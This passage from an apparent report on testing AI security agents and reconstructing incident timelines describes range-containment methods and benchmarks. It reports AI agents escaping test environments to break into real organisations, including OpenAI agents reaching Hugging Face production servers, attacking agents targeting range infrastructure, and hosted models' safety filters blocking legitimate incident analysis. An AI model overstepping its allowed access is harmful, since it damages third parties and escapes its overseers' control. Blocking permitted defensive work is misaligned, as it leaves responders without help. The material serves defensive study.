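An attacking agent can take a different route each time, so runs that start from identical conditions can end differently. If the agent reaches payroll in 3 of 10 runs, the observed success rate is 30%, but the team wants to know the true rate, meaning the share of successes over a very large number of runs.

A standard method finds the lowest and highest true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate were 6.7%, three or more successes in ten runs would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be just as rare. The 95% uncertainty interval therefore runs from about 7% to 65%, so the intruder might succeed anywhere from once in 14 attempts to nearly two times in three. Another common formula gives 11% to 60%.

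| Successful attacks | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 of 1 | 0% | 0% to 98% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |

Comparing two defences is also difficult with so few runs. If the intruder reached payroll in 7 of 10 runs with the direct link and 3 of 10 without it, the difference could be due to chance. Even if removing the link had no effect and the ten successes fell at random among the 20 runs, a gap at least that wide would appear about 18% of the time. With 28 successes in 40 runs with the link and 12 in 40 without it, the corresponding chance is below 0.1%.

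A team can't compensate for having too few runs by counting machines instead. If ten web servers share the same flaw and password, an attacker that breaks into one will probably break into all ten, so the ten break-ins are much closer to one observation than to ten.

### What defending agents have achieved

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also added agents that defended the range during the attack. These agents could change passwords, add firewall rules, stop suspicious processes and isolate machines. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured on two of the eight networks when Claude Opus 4.6 was both attacker and defender. Most of these results come from single runs. The researchers work mainly for Alias Robotics, a security company, and for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two professional exercises.

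| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defender on every machine | One central defender |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one machine did little on the larger network, whichever machine the researchers chose, because the attacker used others with the same weakness. The central defender stopped the attacker completely, at a cost of $1.31. However, on the 30-machine network, the successful defenders' firewall rules made every server unreachable. The score counted only flags, so it did not penalise defenders for blocking legitimate users, such as a web server's customers.

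An earlier study of attack-and-defence contests, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), dealt with this problem. Its agents attacked and defended the same target at the same time, and the defenders had to keep the target's services running. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the study found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence. This is a reason not to take a defender's perfect score at face value when nobody has measured uptime, though it doesn't establish that the two sides are equal.

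The two professional exercises were more realistic, with one imitating a business network and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency. In these exercises, the researchers also tried a smaller model as the defender, alias2-mini, which a company can run on its own hardware. The defenders knew the whole network and had 30 minutes to prepare.

| Exercise | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
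|---|---|---|---|
| Business network | 6 machines lost in one session, 11 in another | 6 machines lost in about 12 hours | 11 machines lost in under 5 hours |
| Two organisations | All machines lost after about 48 hours over several sessions | None lost in about 7 hours | None lost in under 5 hours |

According to the paper, the Opus defender cut the number of machines lost on the business network by 45%, from 11 to 6. But the attacker also took only 6 machines in one of the two undefended sessions, when several workstations crashed. The results vary too much for one defended run to establish a 45% reduction. The attacker took about three times as long with the defender present, which is somewhat better evidence that the defender helped.

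The zeros in the other exercise are also hard to interpret. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own computer and watched a part of the network that the attacker never reached. It never detected the attack, but the attacker still made no progress because the exercise already had strong passwords and limits on repeated sign-in attempts. The Opus defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. But an agent that achieved almost nothing got the same score, so the score can't show how much the Opus defender's work mattered. The defended runs were also much shorter than the 48 hours that the attacker had needed without a defender.

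According to the abstract, defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. That range leaves out some of the paper's weaker results. For example, the attacker captured 60% to 70% of flags on the larger network when one machine was defended, and 11 of 13 machines were lost under alias2-mini.

The records of individual runs are more useful than the totals. On the business network, the Opus defender changed the staff passwords but left the monitoring system with its factory password. The attacker signed in to that system and found a new administrator password in the log of the defender's commands. The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus, but then locked itself out of its own computer. A company can check its live network for both faults without knowing any true success rates.

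Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told the attacker to work quietly, but it scanned and guessed passwords so noisily that the defenders received thousands of alerts. The researchers acknowledge that their results therefore probably exaggerate how well the defenders would detect a real intruder.

### Scoring a defender when the attack keeps changing

If the attacker follows a script, the team can list in advance what the defender should find. At the clerk's company, the list might include the sign-in to the file server and then a direct connection to payroll. An attacking agent might take over an administrator account instead. If the team still scored against the list, a defender that detected the takeover would get no credit for it and would lose a mark for missing a connection that never happened.

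Dreadnode, a security company, designed its Ares system to avoid this. A team of attacking agents breaks into a practice network, and software then converts the record of the attack into an answer key for scoring the defending agents. A language model decides what the attackers try, while a conventional program reads the output of their tools and records only what it can verify. If an attacking agent claims to control an administrator account but the output doesn't support this, the program leaves the claim out of the key. The defenders, who can only read logs and alerts, earn marks for the signs of the attack they recognise, the evidence they attach, and getting the order of events right.

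This makes the scores fair for any one attack, but some attacks are easier to detect than others. If a team updates its defender and the score rises, the second attack may just have been easier to detect. Ares therefore saves each attack and can replay its logs at the original speed, so that the old and new defenders get the same evidence. However, a replayed attack can't respond to what the defender does. If a defender isolated the file server, the logs would continue unchanged. Replays are therefore suitable for testing agents that investigate, but agents that take actions like this need live runs.

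Dreadnode used the replays to let its defending agents revise their own instructions and tools. Over six cycles, the average score on attacks held back from this process rose from 54% to 72%, and the accuracy of the agents' timelines rose from 20% to 68%. Most of the improvement in timelines came from having the agent predict the intruder's next move at every step. Before that, the agents tended to find one compromised account and stop, much as some models did in Simbian's test. These are the company's own figures, but the tools are open source, so outsiders can repeat the work.

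Dreadnode also says its network can generate about 240,000 different attacks, which it calculates by multiplying 300 basic routes by several kinds of variation. Many of these attacks must share most of their steps, so they are worth far fewer than 240,000 independent tests.

An answer key from the attacker can also include events that no defender could have seen. In one demonstration, the attackers took scrambled login data from the network and worked out the password on their own computer, which left no trace in the defenders' logs. The scorer should count such events separately, because they show where the company needs more telemetry and a better agent wouldn't help.

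### How tests reached real organisations

An attacking agent's task in a cyber range is to try whatever might work, and it may cross boundaries that nobody enforces. When defenders blocked the attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attackers targeted the software that hosted the range and the defender's own machine. One attacker found the defender's instructions, which included administrator passwords, on a computer that both agents used. In response, the researchers gave each side its own machine and told the attacker which systems were out of bounds.

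Other tests had a more serious gap because their machines could reach the internet. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left a connection open. In four of the six runs, the fictional target also had the same name as a real website. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, staff normally check such names, but the initial review missed this one.

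Meta disclosed on 5 August 2026 that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had also broken into another organisation's systems, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that gave the model internet access (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Cyber Daily reports that Irregular told Reuters this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed.

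According to Enterprise DNA, Google confirmed that Gemini left its test environment in May and accessed three companies' systems, but the brief notice doesn't identify which boundary was missing.

A correct network setting would have prevented the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, but not those involving OpenAI's models or the UK's AI Security Institute. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face in July had first escaped a sealed environment through an unknown software flaw. In the AI Security Institute's tests, the internet connection was deliberate. ComplexDiscovery reports that agents there took 19 unsanctioned actions without escaping, so those tests lacked an effective limit on what the agents did online.

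### Keeping the range closed

The safest starting point is a range with no route to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published a month after its disclosure, allows only one outside connection, to the model itself, and requires the access keys for that connection to be kept outside the range. It also requires testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. A SOC could do this by having a program inside the range try to contact an outside machine that the company controls, and confirming that nothing arrives. To find less obvious gaps, Anthropic wants the model to try to break out before the tests begin, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

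Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. A laboratory may need that access to find out everything a new model can do. The clerk's company would probably need only copies of the few outside services that matter, such as an email provider and a sign-in page.

A copied server can contain real credentials, so the team should replace every password, key and certificate with one that works nowhere else. An agent that escaped would then have no working credentials to use against the company. The team should also choose target names that can't match a real organisation. A name that was unused when somebody designed the test may belong to a real company a year later, so Irregular now plans to recheck names before each run. Internet standards reserve names ending in ".test" and ".example", so no company can register them, but these endings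 may reveal to the agent that it is in a test.

The agent's instructions should state its limits as orders. Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence is false, the agent has a reason to treat any real system it finds as part of the exercise. The team should also confirm that the task is possible. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 other targets online.

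Monitoring has to run outside the range, where the attacking agent can't alter it. Ordinary security alarms are of little use because nearly everything the agent does is supposed to look like an attack. A simpler rule is to end the run if the agent connects to any address that isn't on the range's list. The monitor should watch every run as it happens. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a team that ran 100 rehearsals would have a 99% chance of seeing no incidents.

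The monitor also needs a way to stop the simulation without the agent's cooperation. Closing the agent's program isn't enough, because anything it has installed on other machines may keep running. The stop should cut the range's network connections and pause all its machines from outside the range. To test it, the team can run a harmless program on several machines that repeatedly tries to send messages out, then trigger the stop and time how long the messages take to cease. The team should repeat the test after each rebuild of the range.

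## Reconstructing an incident timeline

To write an incident timeline, the SOC has to work out what an intruder did from the records that survive. Agents can do much of the searching, and one system finds where an attack began about nine times in ten. There is much less evidence on whether agents can correctly identify which event caused which.

### Securing the records

Before any person or agent starts to investigate, the team should suspend the automatic deletion of logs. Most systems delete old logs to save space. If the clerk's company keeps laptop records for only ten days, the record of the password-stealing program, already a week old at the time of the alert, will be deleted three days later.

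*SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence for this step. It describes an agent, built with the security team of a large internet company, that traces attacks back to their origin. The paper attributes 61.8% of the agent's failures to logs that had already expired and only 3.6% to unsupported conclusions by the language model.

The team then copies each log and disk and computes a hash of the copy, a short string that changes if even one character does. It stores the originals where nobody can edit them and gives agents read-only access to the copies. Some evidence exists only in a machine's memory, so staff should capture it before they switch off the clerk's laptop.

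Next, the team lists its sources and notes each one's time zone, the kinds of activity it records, its first and last surviving records, and any gaps. Suppose the file server has no records from 02:50 to 03:30. Perhaps nothing happened, or the logging program crashed, or the intruder stopped it. If the server normally writes a routine record every minute, the first explanation is wrong. An agent that doesn't know about the gap may search those forty minutes, find nothing, and report that the intruder had left.

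A conventional program can convert the logs into one format, with the same fields for time, machine, account and action. *Advancing Cyber Incident Timeline Analysis Through Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models* (Loumachi, Ghanem and Ferrag, 2025) names two widely used tools: Plaso, which extracts dated events, and Timesketch, which helps investigators view and correlate them. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), conversion also reduced one five-minute recording from 1,229,728 lines to 5,198. The compact format improved Llama 4 Maverick's scores on all four of the paper's tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well or better with raw lines, so a team should try both formats with its own model.

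One event often appears in several logs. The 02:31 session might be in the logs of the file server, the firewall and the sign-in service, and the timeline should show it as one event with three sources. But ten failed sign-ins within a minute are ten events, even if their records are identical apart from the time, and a poorly written program could merge them.

### Correcting the clocks

Records from different machines can't go into one timeline until their timestamps are consistent. Converting them all to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) removes time-zone mistakes, like the one agent B made when it placed the copying of the 40 files an hour too early, but it doesn't correct for a machine's clock being wrong.

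Suppose a file server with an accurate clock records a login at 10:02:10. At 10:03:00, the intruder uses that login to transfer data out through the firewall. The firewall's clock is 90 seconds slow, so it records the transfer at 10:01:30, 40 seconds before the login. An agent that trusted both logs would conclude that the transfer was unrelated to the login, and might start looking for a second compromised account.

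To find the error, the team looks for an event that both machines recorded. Here it finds a connection with the same addresses and port numbers in both logs.

| Event | Source | Recorded time | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | File server | 10:02:10 | 10:02:10 |
| Transfer | Firewall | 10:01:30 | 10:03:00 |
| Shared connection | File server | 10:06:00 | 10:06:00 |
| Shared connection | Firewall | 10:04:30 | 10:06:00 |

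The two records of the shared connection are 90 seconds apart. Adding 90 seconds to the firewall's times moves the transfer to 10:03:00, which is 50 seconds after the login.

The shared connection shows the difference between the two clocks, which is enough to put events on these machines in order. It doesn't show which clock is wrong, so the team needs a third clock it trusts to get the true times, perhaps that of a cloud service that recorded the same connection.

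A single shared event can also mislead. Some firewalls record a connection when it closes, while the server may record it when it opens, so a connection that lasted 30 seconds would look like a 30-second clock error. Comparing several shared events, from before and after the transfer, would reveal this and show whether the clock error was growing. If the firewall was 80 seconds slow at 08:00 and 100 seconds slow at 12:00, then 90 seconds is a fair estimate for 10:00, provided nobody reset the clock in between.

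If the estimate could be wrong by five seconds either way, the transfer took place between 10:02:55 and 10:03:05, still well after the login. Two events only three seconds apart would have to go into the timeline with their order marked as unknown.

Times can be unreliable even in a planned exercise. Anand and colleagues took some of their cases from logs that DARPA, a US military research agency, published with a written timeline of the attacks. The written times often differed from the logs by seconds, so the researchers searched near each stated time for matching file names, process numbers and network addresses. Agents should match events in the same way, and should keep each original time in the timeline beside the corrected one so that a reviewer can check or undo the correction.

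### Tracing causes and effects

The investigation starts from an event the team is sure of, usually the alert. The investigator works backwards from it, asking what each event required. The 02:14 sign-in required the clerk's password, so the investigator looks for anything that could have exposed it. The investigator also works forwards, asking what each event made possible. The 02:31 session gave the intruder access to the file server, so the next searches cover the files the account opened and any other accounts that signed in from the same address. Building an attack graph involves similar questions, but each step in an incident timeline needs evidence that it happened.

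The number of possible causes can grow very quickly. If a program read 500 files before it contacted a suspicious address, any of them might have caused the connection, and each file has its own possible sources to trace. Researchers call this dependency explosion. A tracing program that follows every link leaves the analyst with too much harmless activity to sort through, but discarding unlikely links may remove the real cause.

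The timeline should keep what the logs record separate from what the investigator infers. For the clerk's case, it might look like this.

| Time | Event | Evidence | Type | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | A password-stealing program ran on the laptop | Laptop record | Observed | High |
| During that week | The program sent the clerk's password to the intruder | No direct record | Inferred | Medium |
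| 02:14 | Somebody signed in to the clerk's account from abroad | Sign-in record | Observed | High |
| 02:14 | That person was not the clerk | Phone call with the clerk | Inferred | High |
| 02:31 | The account opened a session on the file server | Session record | Observed | High |
| 02:44 | The account copied 40 files | Copy record | Observed | High |
| 02:50 to 03:30 | Unknown | No file-server records | Gap | None |

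Managers will probably care most about the second row, because it explains how the intruder got in, but it has the weakest evidence. If the report stated that explanation as fact, nobody would check whether the clerk had used the same password on a website that later leaked it.

### Three ways to automate the work

Researchers have automated parts of this work in three main ways. Loumachi and colleagues' GenDFIR system retrieves records relevant to a question and gives them to a language model. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does the same. *CyberSleuth* (Fumero, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the investigation among specialised agents, and SherAgent traces causes backwards one search at a time. The table gives the main published results for three of the four systems. Each test scored a different task,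 so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods.

| System | Test data | Task | Best result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadet and colleagues | 17 recorded malware infections | Answer questions about the infection | 94% recall | Without retrieval, recall fell from 100% to 50% on one infection |
| Cadet and colleagues | One staged attack with 26 steps | List the steps | 96% recall, 100% precision | Other models: 46% to 81% recall |
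| Fumero and colleagues | 10 attacks on online services | Name the software flaw | 80% correct | On 20 other attacks: 68%, against 14% for an earlier agent |
| Li and colleagues | 175 real alerts | Find the intruder's entry point | 92.2% correct | Company's own tool: 61.1%; best academic system: 28.5% |

### Retrieving the relevant records

A language model can't read millions of log lines at once. Retrieval systems therefore split the logs into pieces and convert each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They convert the question the same way, then give the model the pieces whose numbers are closest to the question's.

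GenDFIR reconstructs incident timelines with Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for a company to run on its own hardware. Loumachi and colleagues wanted one system to analyse individual records and connect them into a timeline, because investigators otherwise need several tools. They tested it on synthetic incidents and had people help to judge the results. Synthetic incidents are a weak test because their writers can easily leave out the expired logs and wrong clocks that make real incidents difficult.

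Cadet and colleagues used real recordings of malware and added a step before retrieval, in which a library of fixed queries summarises the raw events by grouping and counting them. The system then retrieves the seven most relevant summaries for each question. In one infection, network alerts gave the infected machine's address but not its user. The model combined the alerts with sign-in records, which linked the address to a user, and web records, which linked it to a downloaded file.

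Many models struggled to combine evidence in this way. Of the 129 questions, 42 had answers spread over several summaries. Claude Sonnet 4 found 89% of the facts those questions asked for, while the four OpenAI models found 47% to 53%. DeepSeek V3 found 78% of those facts and reached 89% recall across all the questions. It cost less than a cent per infection, compared with 12 cents for Claude Sonnet 4.

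The comparison without retrieval is less informative than it looks. The log of the infection had 3,694 records, but Claude Sonnet 4 received only the first 158 and the OpenAI models only the first 22. Those records were mostly from before the attack, so no model could have found the intruder's servers in them. A fairer comparison would have let an agent search the full log itself.

The staged attack is closer to a real timeline. It came from an exercise in which an attacker and a defending team competed for control of a Windows network, and its 26 steps took place within 16 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 each listed 25 of the steps and reported no false ones, while GPT-5-mini listed only 12. The best models also recognised that a user's request for a digital certificate naming the administrator had enabled a later sign-in as the administrator. Either event might look legitimate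 alone, but together they showed how the intruder had gained control.

However, this test didn't depend on retrieval, because the nine queries produced only nine summaries and the model could read them all. Cadet and colleagues had also developed their queries using known attack data, and the only step that both models missed was one a query had failed to extract. The queries could miss an intruder who did something unfamiliar, and the model would then read nothing about them.

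Other failures came from arbitrary limits. One query kept only the ten most common network addresses, which dropped an eleventh that belonged to the intruder. On the largest recording, recall rose from 27% to 98% when the researchers tripled the amount of text the model could receive. They found such limits on the same recordings they used for scoring, so results on new incidents may be worse.

### Dividing the work among specialists

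CyberSleuth works from recordings of network traffic. It has to identify the service under attack and the flaw the attacker tried to use, then decide whether the attack succeeded. Fumero and colleagues compared three designs on 20 attacks, using GPT-4o for each.

In the first design, one agent chose individual packets of data to read. It tended to lose focus and named the right flaw in 28% of runs. In the second, the main agent sent instructions to an assistant that operated the traffic-analysis tool, but the instructions were often too vague, and the rate rose only to 35%. In the third, which was simpler, one agent summarised each conversation in the recording, and a second read the summaries and searched the web for matching flaws. This design reached 45%. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 then raised the rate to 68%, so the design and the model made similar differences.

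The third design has a serious drawback for timelines, because the second agent can't return to the raw traffic to recover clues the summary leaves out. The summaries cover the content of conversations, so the agent missed evidence in how connections opened and closed. An agent that builds a timeline should be able to open the original record behind every summary it reads.

The final test, on flaws that became public in 2025, covered only ten attacks involving five different flaws, and the recordings contained no unrelated traffic. CyberSleuth gave 8 correct answers out of 10, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97% by the method used earlier for range runs. It reported no attack in ten harmless recordings of ordinary browsing, though it flagged possible password guessing in the two where the testers had deliberately typed wrong passwords.

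Twenty-five volunteers gave CyberSleuth's reports average scores above 4.2 out of 5 for completeness, usefulness and logic. But Fumero and colleagues showed them only four cases, all of which the agent had solved, and 12 of the volunteers rated their own expertise as low. So the ratings can't show whether readers would notice a mistake in a well-written report.

### Following causes across missing records

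Older tracing programs follow recorded links from one event to the next and stop when a link is missing. SherAgent was designed to search across such gaps. In one case, an alert showed a program contacting a malicious address, but the log had no record of the script it was running. SherAgent found the script's name in the text of a command, searched for the file and found that it had been renamed from an ordinary document. To trace the document's origin, the agent searched for its name with and without the file extension, but found nothing useful. It then searched for the name of the document's folder and found the archive that had contained the document and the program that had downloaded it.

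When SherAgent connects two events that have no recorded link between them, it labels the connection "potential correlation". It keeps its findings in a tree, pursues at most three leads from each search, and can return to an earlier branch if a lead turns up nothing useful. It stops when it finds an entry point that fits one of five categories, such as a downloaded file or password guessing. A sign-in with a stolen password, as in the clerk's case, doesn't clearly fit any of them.

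The headline comparison overstates SherAgent's advantage in everyday work because 71% of its alerts (125 of 175) had missing records, compared with 11.4% of the company's cases. The table shows results for alerts with and without missing records, then combines them using each group's share of the company's cases. DepImpact is the academic system that scored 28.5%.

| System | Missing records | Complete records | Company's mix of cases |
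|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SherAgent | 89.6% | 98.7% | 98% |
| Company's own tool | 54.9% | 76.7% | 74% |
| DepImpact | 0% | 100% | 89% |

DepImpact found the entry point in every case with complete records, but Li and colleagues gave it credit if the right entry point appeared anywhere in its output, even alongside wrong ones. DepImpact left the analyst an average of 191 items to look through, compared with 14 for SherAgent. SherAgent is therefore most valuable when records are missing or an analyst has little time to sort the results.

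The researchers also included 25 cases in which the surviving logs could not show how the intruder got in, so the correct answer was to say that. SherAgent invented an entry point in two or three of the 25 on each run, while the company's own tool did so in 17 to 22. The comparison is unfair to the company's tool because the researchers chose cases for which it had already invented an answer. SherAgent's rate of about one in ten is still too high to accept its answer without checking the records.

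SherAgent has since processed 53,849 live alerts, and staff who checked 980 of its investigations judged more than 96% successful. In the researchers' tests, each investigation took about three minutes and cost about ten cents. All these scores cover only the entry point, so an account that was wrong about everything the intruder did afterwards could still score well.

### Mistaking harmless events for an attack

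A timeline is also wrong if it includes ordinary activity. In their June 2026 benchmark, Anand and colleagues tested for this error with 51 scenarios, some staged in a laboratory and others taken from the DARPA logs. Five models from 2025 had to triage alerts and find persistence mechanisms, lateral movement and data theft.

The models did best on data theft, where GPT-5 found all seven thefts with three false alarms. Lateral movement was much harder to detect. On the DARPA logs, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most instances, 7 of 19, but it also reported 30 false ones, so its precision was 19%. Its false-positive rate was only 0.05% because the benchmark divides false alarms by the number of log lines, which was more than 61,000 in this case.

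Misleading names caused many of the errors. At least four of the five models made the same 19 false alarms, and in 18 of these they relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. For example, two models cited the name of a harmless scheduled task, "clear_logs", as strong evidence that somebody was hiding their tracks. In 17 of the 19, the models also pointed to the sequence of events, such as one system program starting another. A model can therefore build a convincing chain of causes from routine maintenance alone. It may also overlook an intruder who gives a malicious file a harmless-sounding name.

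Four of the 19 errors were debatable because they involved activity that a cautious team might want to investigate, such as switching off a system's integrity checks, although DARPA had labelled it harmless. Another 350 false alarms came from only one or two models, so comparing two agents' timelines could expose many of them.

Anand and colleagues also looked at some of the false alarms and told the models more precisely what to look for and what to ignore, which raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score on persistence from 0.12 to 0.58. Part of this gain may not carry over to new logs, because the false alarms that guided the changes came from the benchmark itself.

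The benchmark provides little evidence of how well models reconstruct long chains of events. Most of the DARPA scenarios last 20 seconds to a minute, and the models read longer logs in separate pieces, so a model could do well without connecting an email to a sign-in twelve hours later.

### Scoring a timeline

Suppose a staged attack had 40 events and the agent reports 36, of which 30 are correct. Its precision is 30 out of 36, or 83%, and its recall is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The team has to decide beforehand what counts as correct. It might require the right machine, account and action, and a timestamp that, after clock correction, is within five seconds of the actual time. If the agent lists one login twice, the second entry should count as wrong.

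The team should review each of the six wrong entries and ten missing events, because some mistakes matter more than others. An invented visit to the payroll database could lead the company to send a false warning to every employee, while an extra failed login would probably do no harm. The team should also compare the agent's stated confidence with its accuracy. If 19 of the 20 entries marked high confidence were correct, but only 11 of the other 16 were, the labels are useful to a reviewer.

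Precision and recall don't show whether the events are in the right order. One way to score order is to count how many pairs of correct events the agent put in the right order. Thirty events make 435 pairs. If the agent made the firewall mistake and placed the transfer just before the login, it would still get 434 pairs right, or 99.8%, even though it had reversed the most important step in the attack.

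Causal links need their own score because an agent can put events in the right order and still connect them wrongly. In the clerk's case, the email with a link to a fake sign-in page arrived before the 02:14 sign-in, but the web log shows that nobody at the company opened the page. An agent that lists the email before the sign-in has the order right, but it would be wrong to conclude that the email led to the sign-in.

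Suppose the staged attack has 50 causal links, each joining two events. The agent can find a link only if it has found both events. It found 75% of the events, so if the missing events are spread at random, it has both ends of about 56% of the links, or 28 of the 50. If it reports 25 links and 21 are correct, its precision is 84%. Its recall over all 50 links is 42%, which measures how much of the attack the timeline explains. Its recall over the 28 links it could have found is 75%, which measures how well it connects the events it found.

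None of the tests above reported separate scores for events, order and causal links. A SOC that wants to use an agent to reconstruct whole timelines will have to measure each of these itself.

### Challenging the account

A program can catch the simplest invented events by looking up every record the agent cites and checking that the user account, machine and time match. It can't check whether the agent has interpreted the record correctly, and an inferred event may have no record to look up. The team needs a person who did not help write the timeline to check the agent's interpretations and any inferred events.

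The person reviewing an agent's timeline should start with the inferences that a serious decision depends on. For each causal link, the reviewer asks what else could have caused the second event and what other records should exist if the link is real. It may help to read the records before the agent's timeline, because a fluent explanation makes alternatives harder to think of.

The records may also be false. An intruder who controls the file server can delete entries or write new ones, so the reviewer should compare its log with records the intruder could not reach, such as copies sent to another machine. If the server's log shows no activity at 02:55 but the firewall recorded a large transfer from the server at that time, the reviewer should record the conflict in the timeline. Gaps in a log's numbering can also reveal deleted entries. The team should have less confidence in anything that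 only the compromised server recorded.

Li and colleagues warn that an intruder could also steer SherAgent's reasoning by putting misleading words in a command. They suggest removing the parts of the command that have no effect and checking what remains against the rest of the investigation. A reviewer would need to read the original command, not just the agent's summary, to have a chance of noticing the trick.

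### Keeping evidence for a court

A timeline may end up in a criminal trial, an insurance dispute or an employment case. The rules of evidence differ between countries, so the company should ask a lawyer early what it must keep. It will generally need to show where each record came from and that nobody has changed it since. That means keeping the original logs and disks, their hashes, and a list of everyone who has held or copied them. It should also keep the versions of the programs that converted the logs and the calculation behind every clock correction. An opposing lawyer could reasonably ask why a transfer that the firewall recorded at 10:01:30 appears in the timeline at 10:03:00, and the company would need these records to answer.

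The team should keep a separate record of the agent's work. This should include the drafts, model versions and empty searches that the team already saves when comparing agents, as well as the agent's instructions, every result the agent received, and who changed or approved each finding. If the agent first blamed the fake sign-in page and later the program on the laptop, the other side in a legal dispute may be entitled to know.

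Saving all this doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the investigation. A supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time of the trial, and even the same model can give a different answer when run again. SherAgent's three runs disagreed in about one case in nine. The company's evidence should therefore be the records themselves, and an analyst should be able to explain under questioning how they support each finding.

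## A worked case: the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Investigators of a real intrusion have no definitive record of what happened, so the best they can do is check their account against other people's. This is unusually easy for the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, a team of outside investigators and the company whose agents carried out the attack all published accounts between 16 July and 26 August 2026, and the later accounts corrected the earlier ones on several points.

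The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit software flaws. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, without the company's usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI reports that the agents reached the internet on 8 July through a flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. They found exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, took over a stranger's test application to use as a base, and on 11 July broke into Hugging Face's production servers with a malicious dataset. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent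 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part.

### From alerts to a reconstruction

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its security telemetry. According to its first notice of the intrusion, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the attack by correlating several of the signals that the model had picked out, rather than from any single alert. The notice doesn't give the time of detection or the system's usual number of false alarms, so it is evidence that such triage can work, but not of how well.

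The intruders first extracted files from a server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and the last action that Hugging Face recovered came nearly 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alerts didn't reach responders that quickly over that weekend. The response doesn't fully explain why the attack ended. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July for reasons nobody has explained. The remaining agents still copied private source code the next night.

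Hugging Face then ran analysis agents over a log of the attackers' actions. The agents rebuilt the order of events, listed traces that could help to recognise the attack, worked out which credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. According to the first notice, the log held more than 17,000 events. The summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, gives a count of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Schneier reproduces this summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

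Most victims won't have evidence this good. Hugging Face's own logs covered only what reached its systems, but while fighting the intrusion it also recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine they used as a base, and matched them with its platform's records. The agents had encrypted many of their files and commands but left encryption keys behind, according to a Cloud Security Alliance review described in iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*. Hugging Face's timeline would have been much shorter if the agents had been more careful.

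The figure of 17,600 counts the recovered steps of the whole campaign, including preparation on a third party's machine. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613, and 4,914 of those actions, or 28%, date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production servers. The figure leaves out anything the recovered logs did not record.

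Hugging Face estimates that its analysis agents did in hours what would usually take days. It published no timings, and nobody repeated the analysis without agents for comparison. The detailed timeline came out 11 days after the first notice. Some of that time probably went on repairs and on removing secrets from the text, but "hours" can't cover all the work behind the final account. Vectra AI, a security vendor, later reported the estimate as "about an hour" and attributed that figure to Hugging Face.

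### When hosted models refuse the work

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading models through their developers' commercial services. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. Punto Informatico's *Hugging Face* names the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. This is difficult to do from the request alone, because a defender asking what a captured script does and an attacker asking why the same script failed may send nearly the same text.

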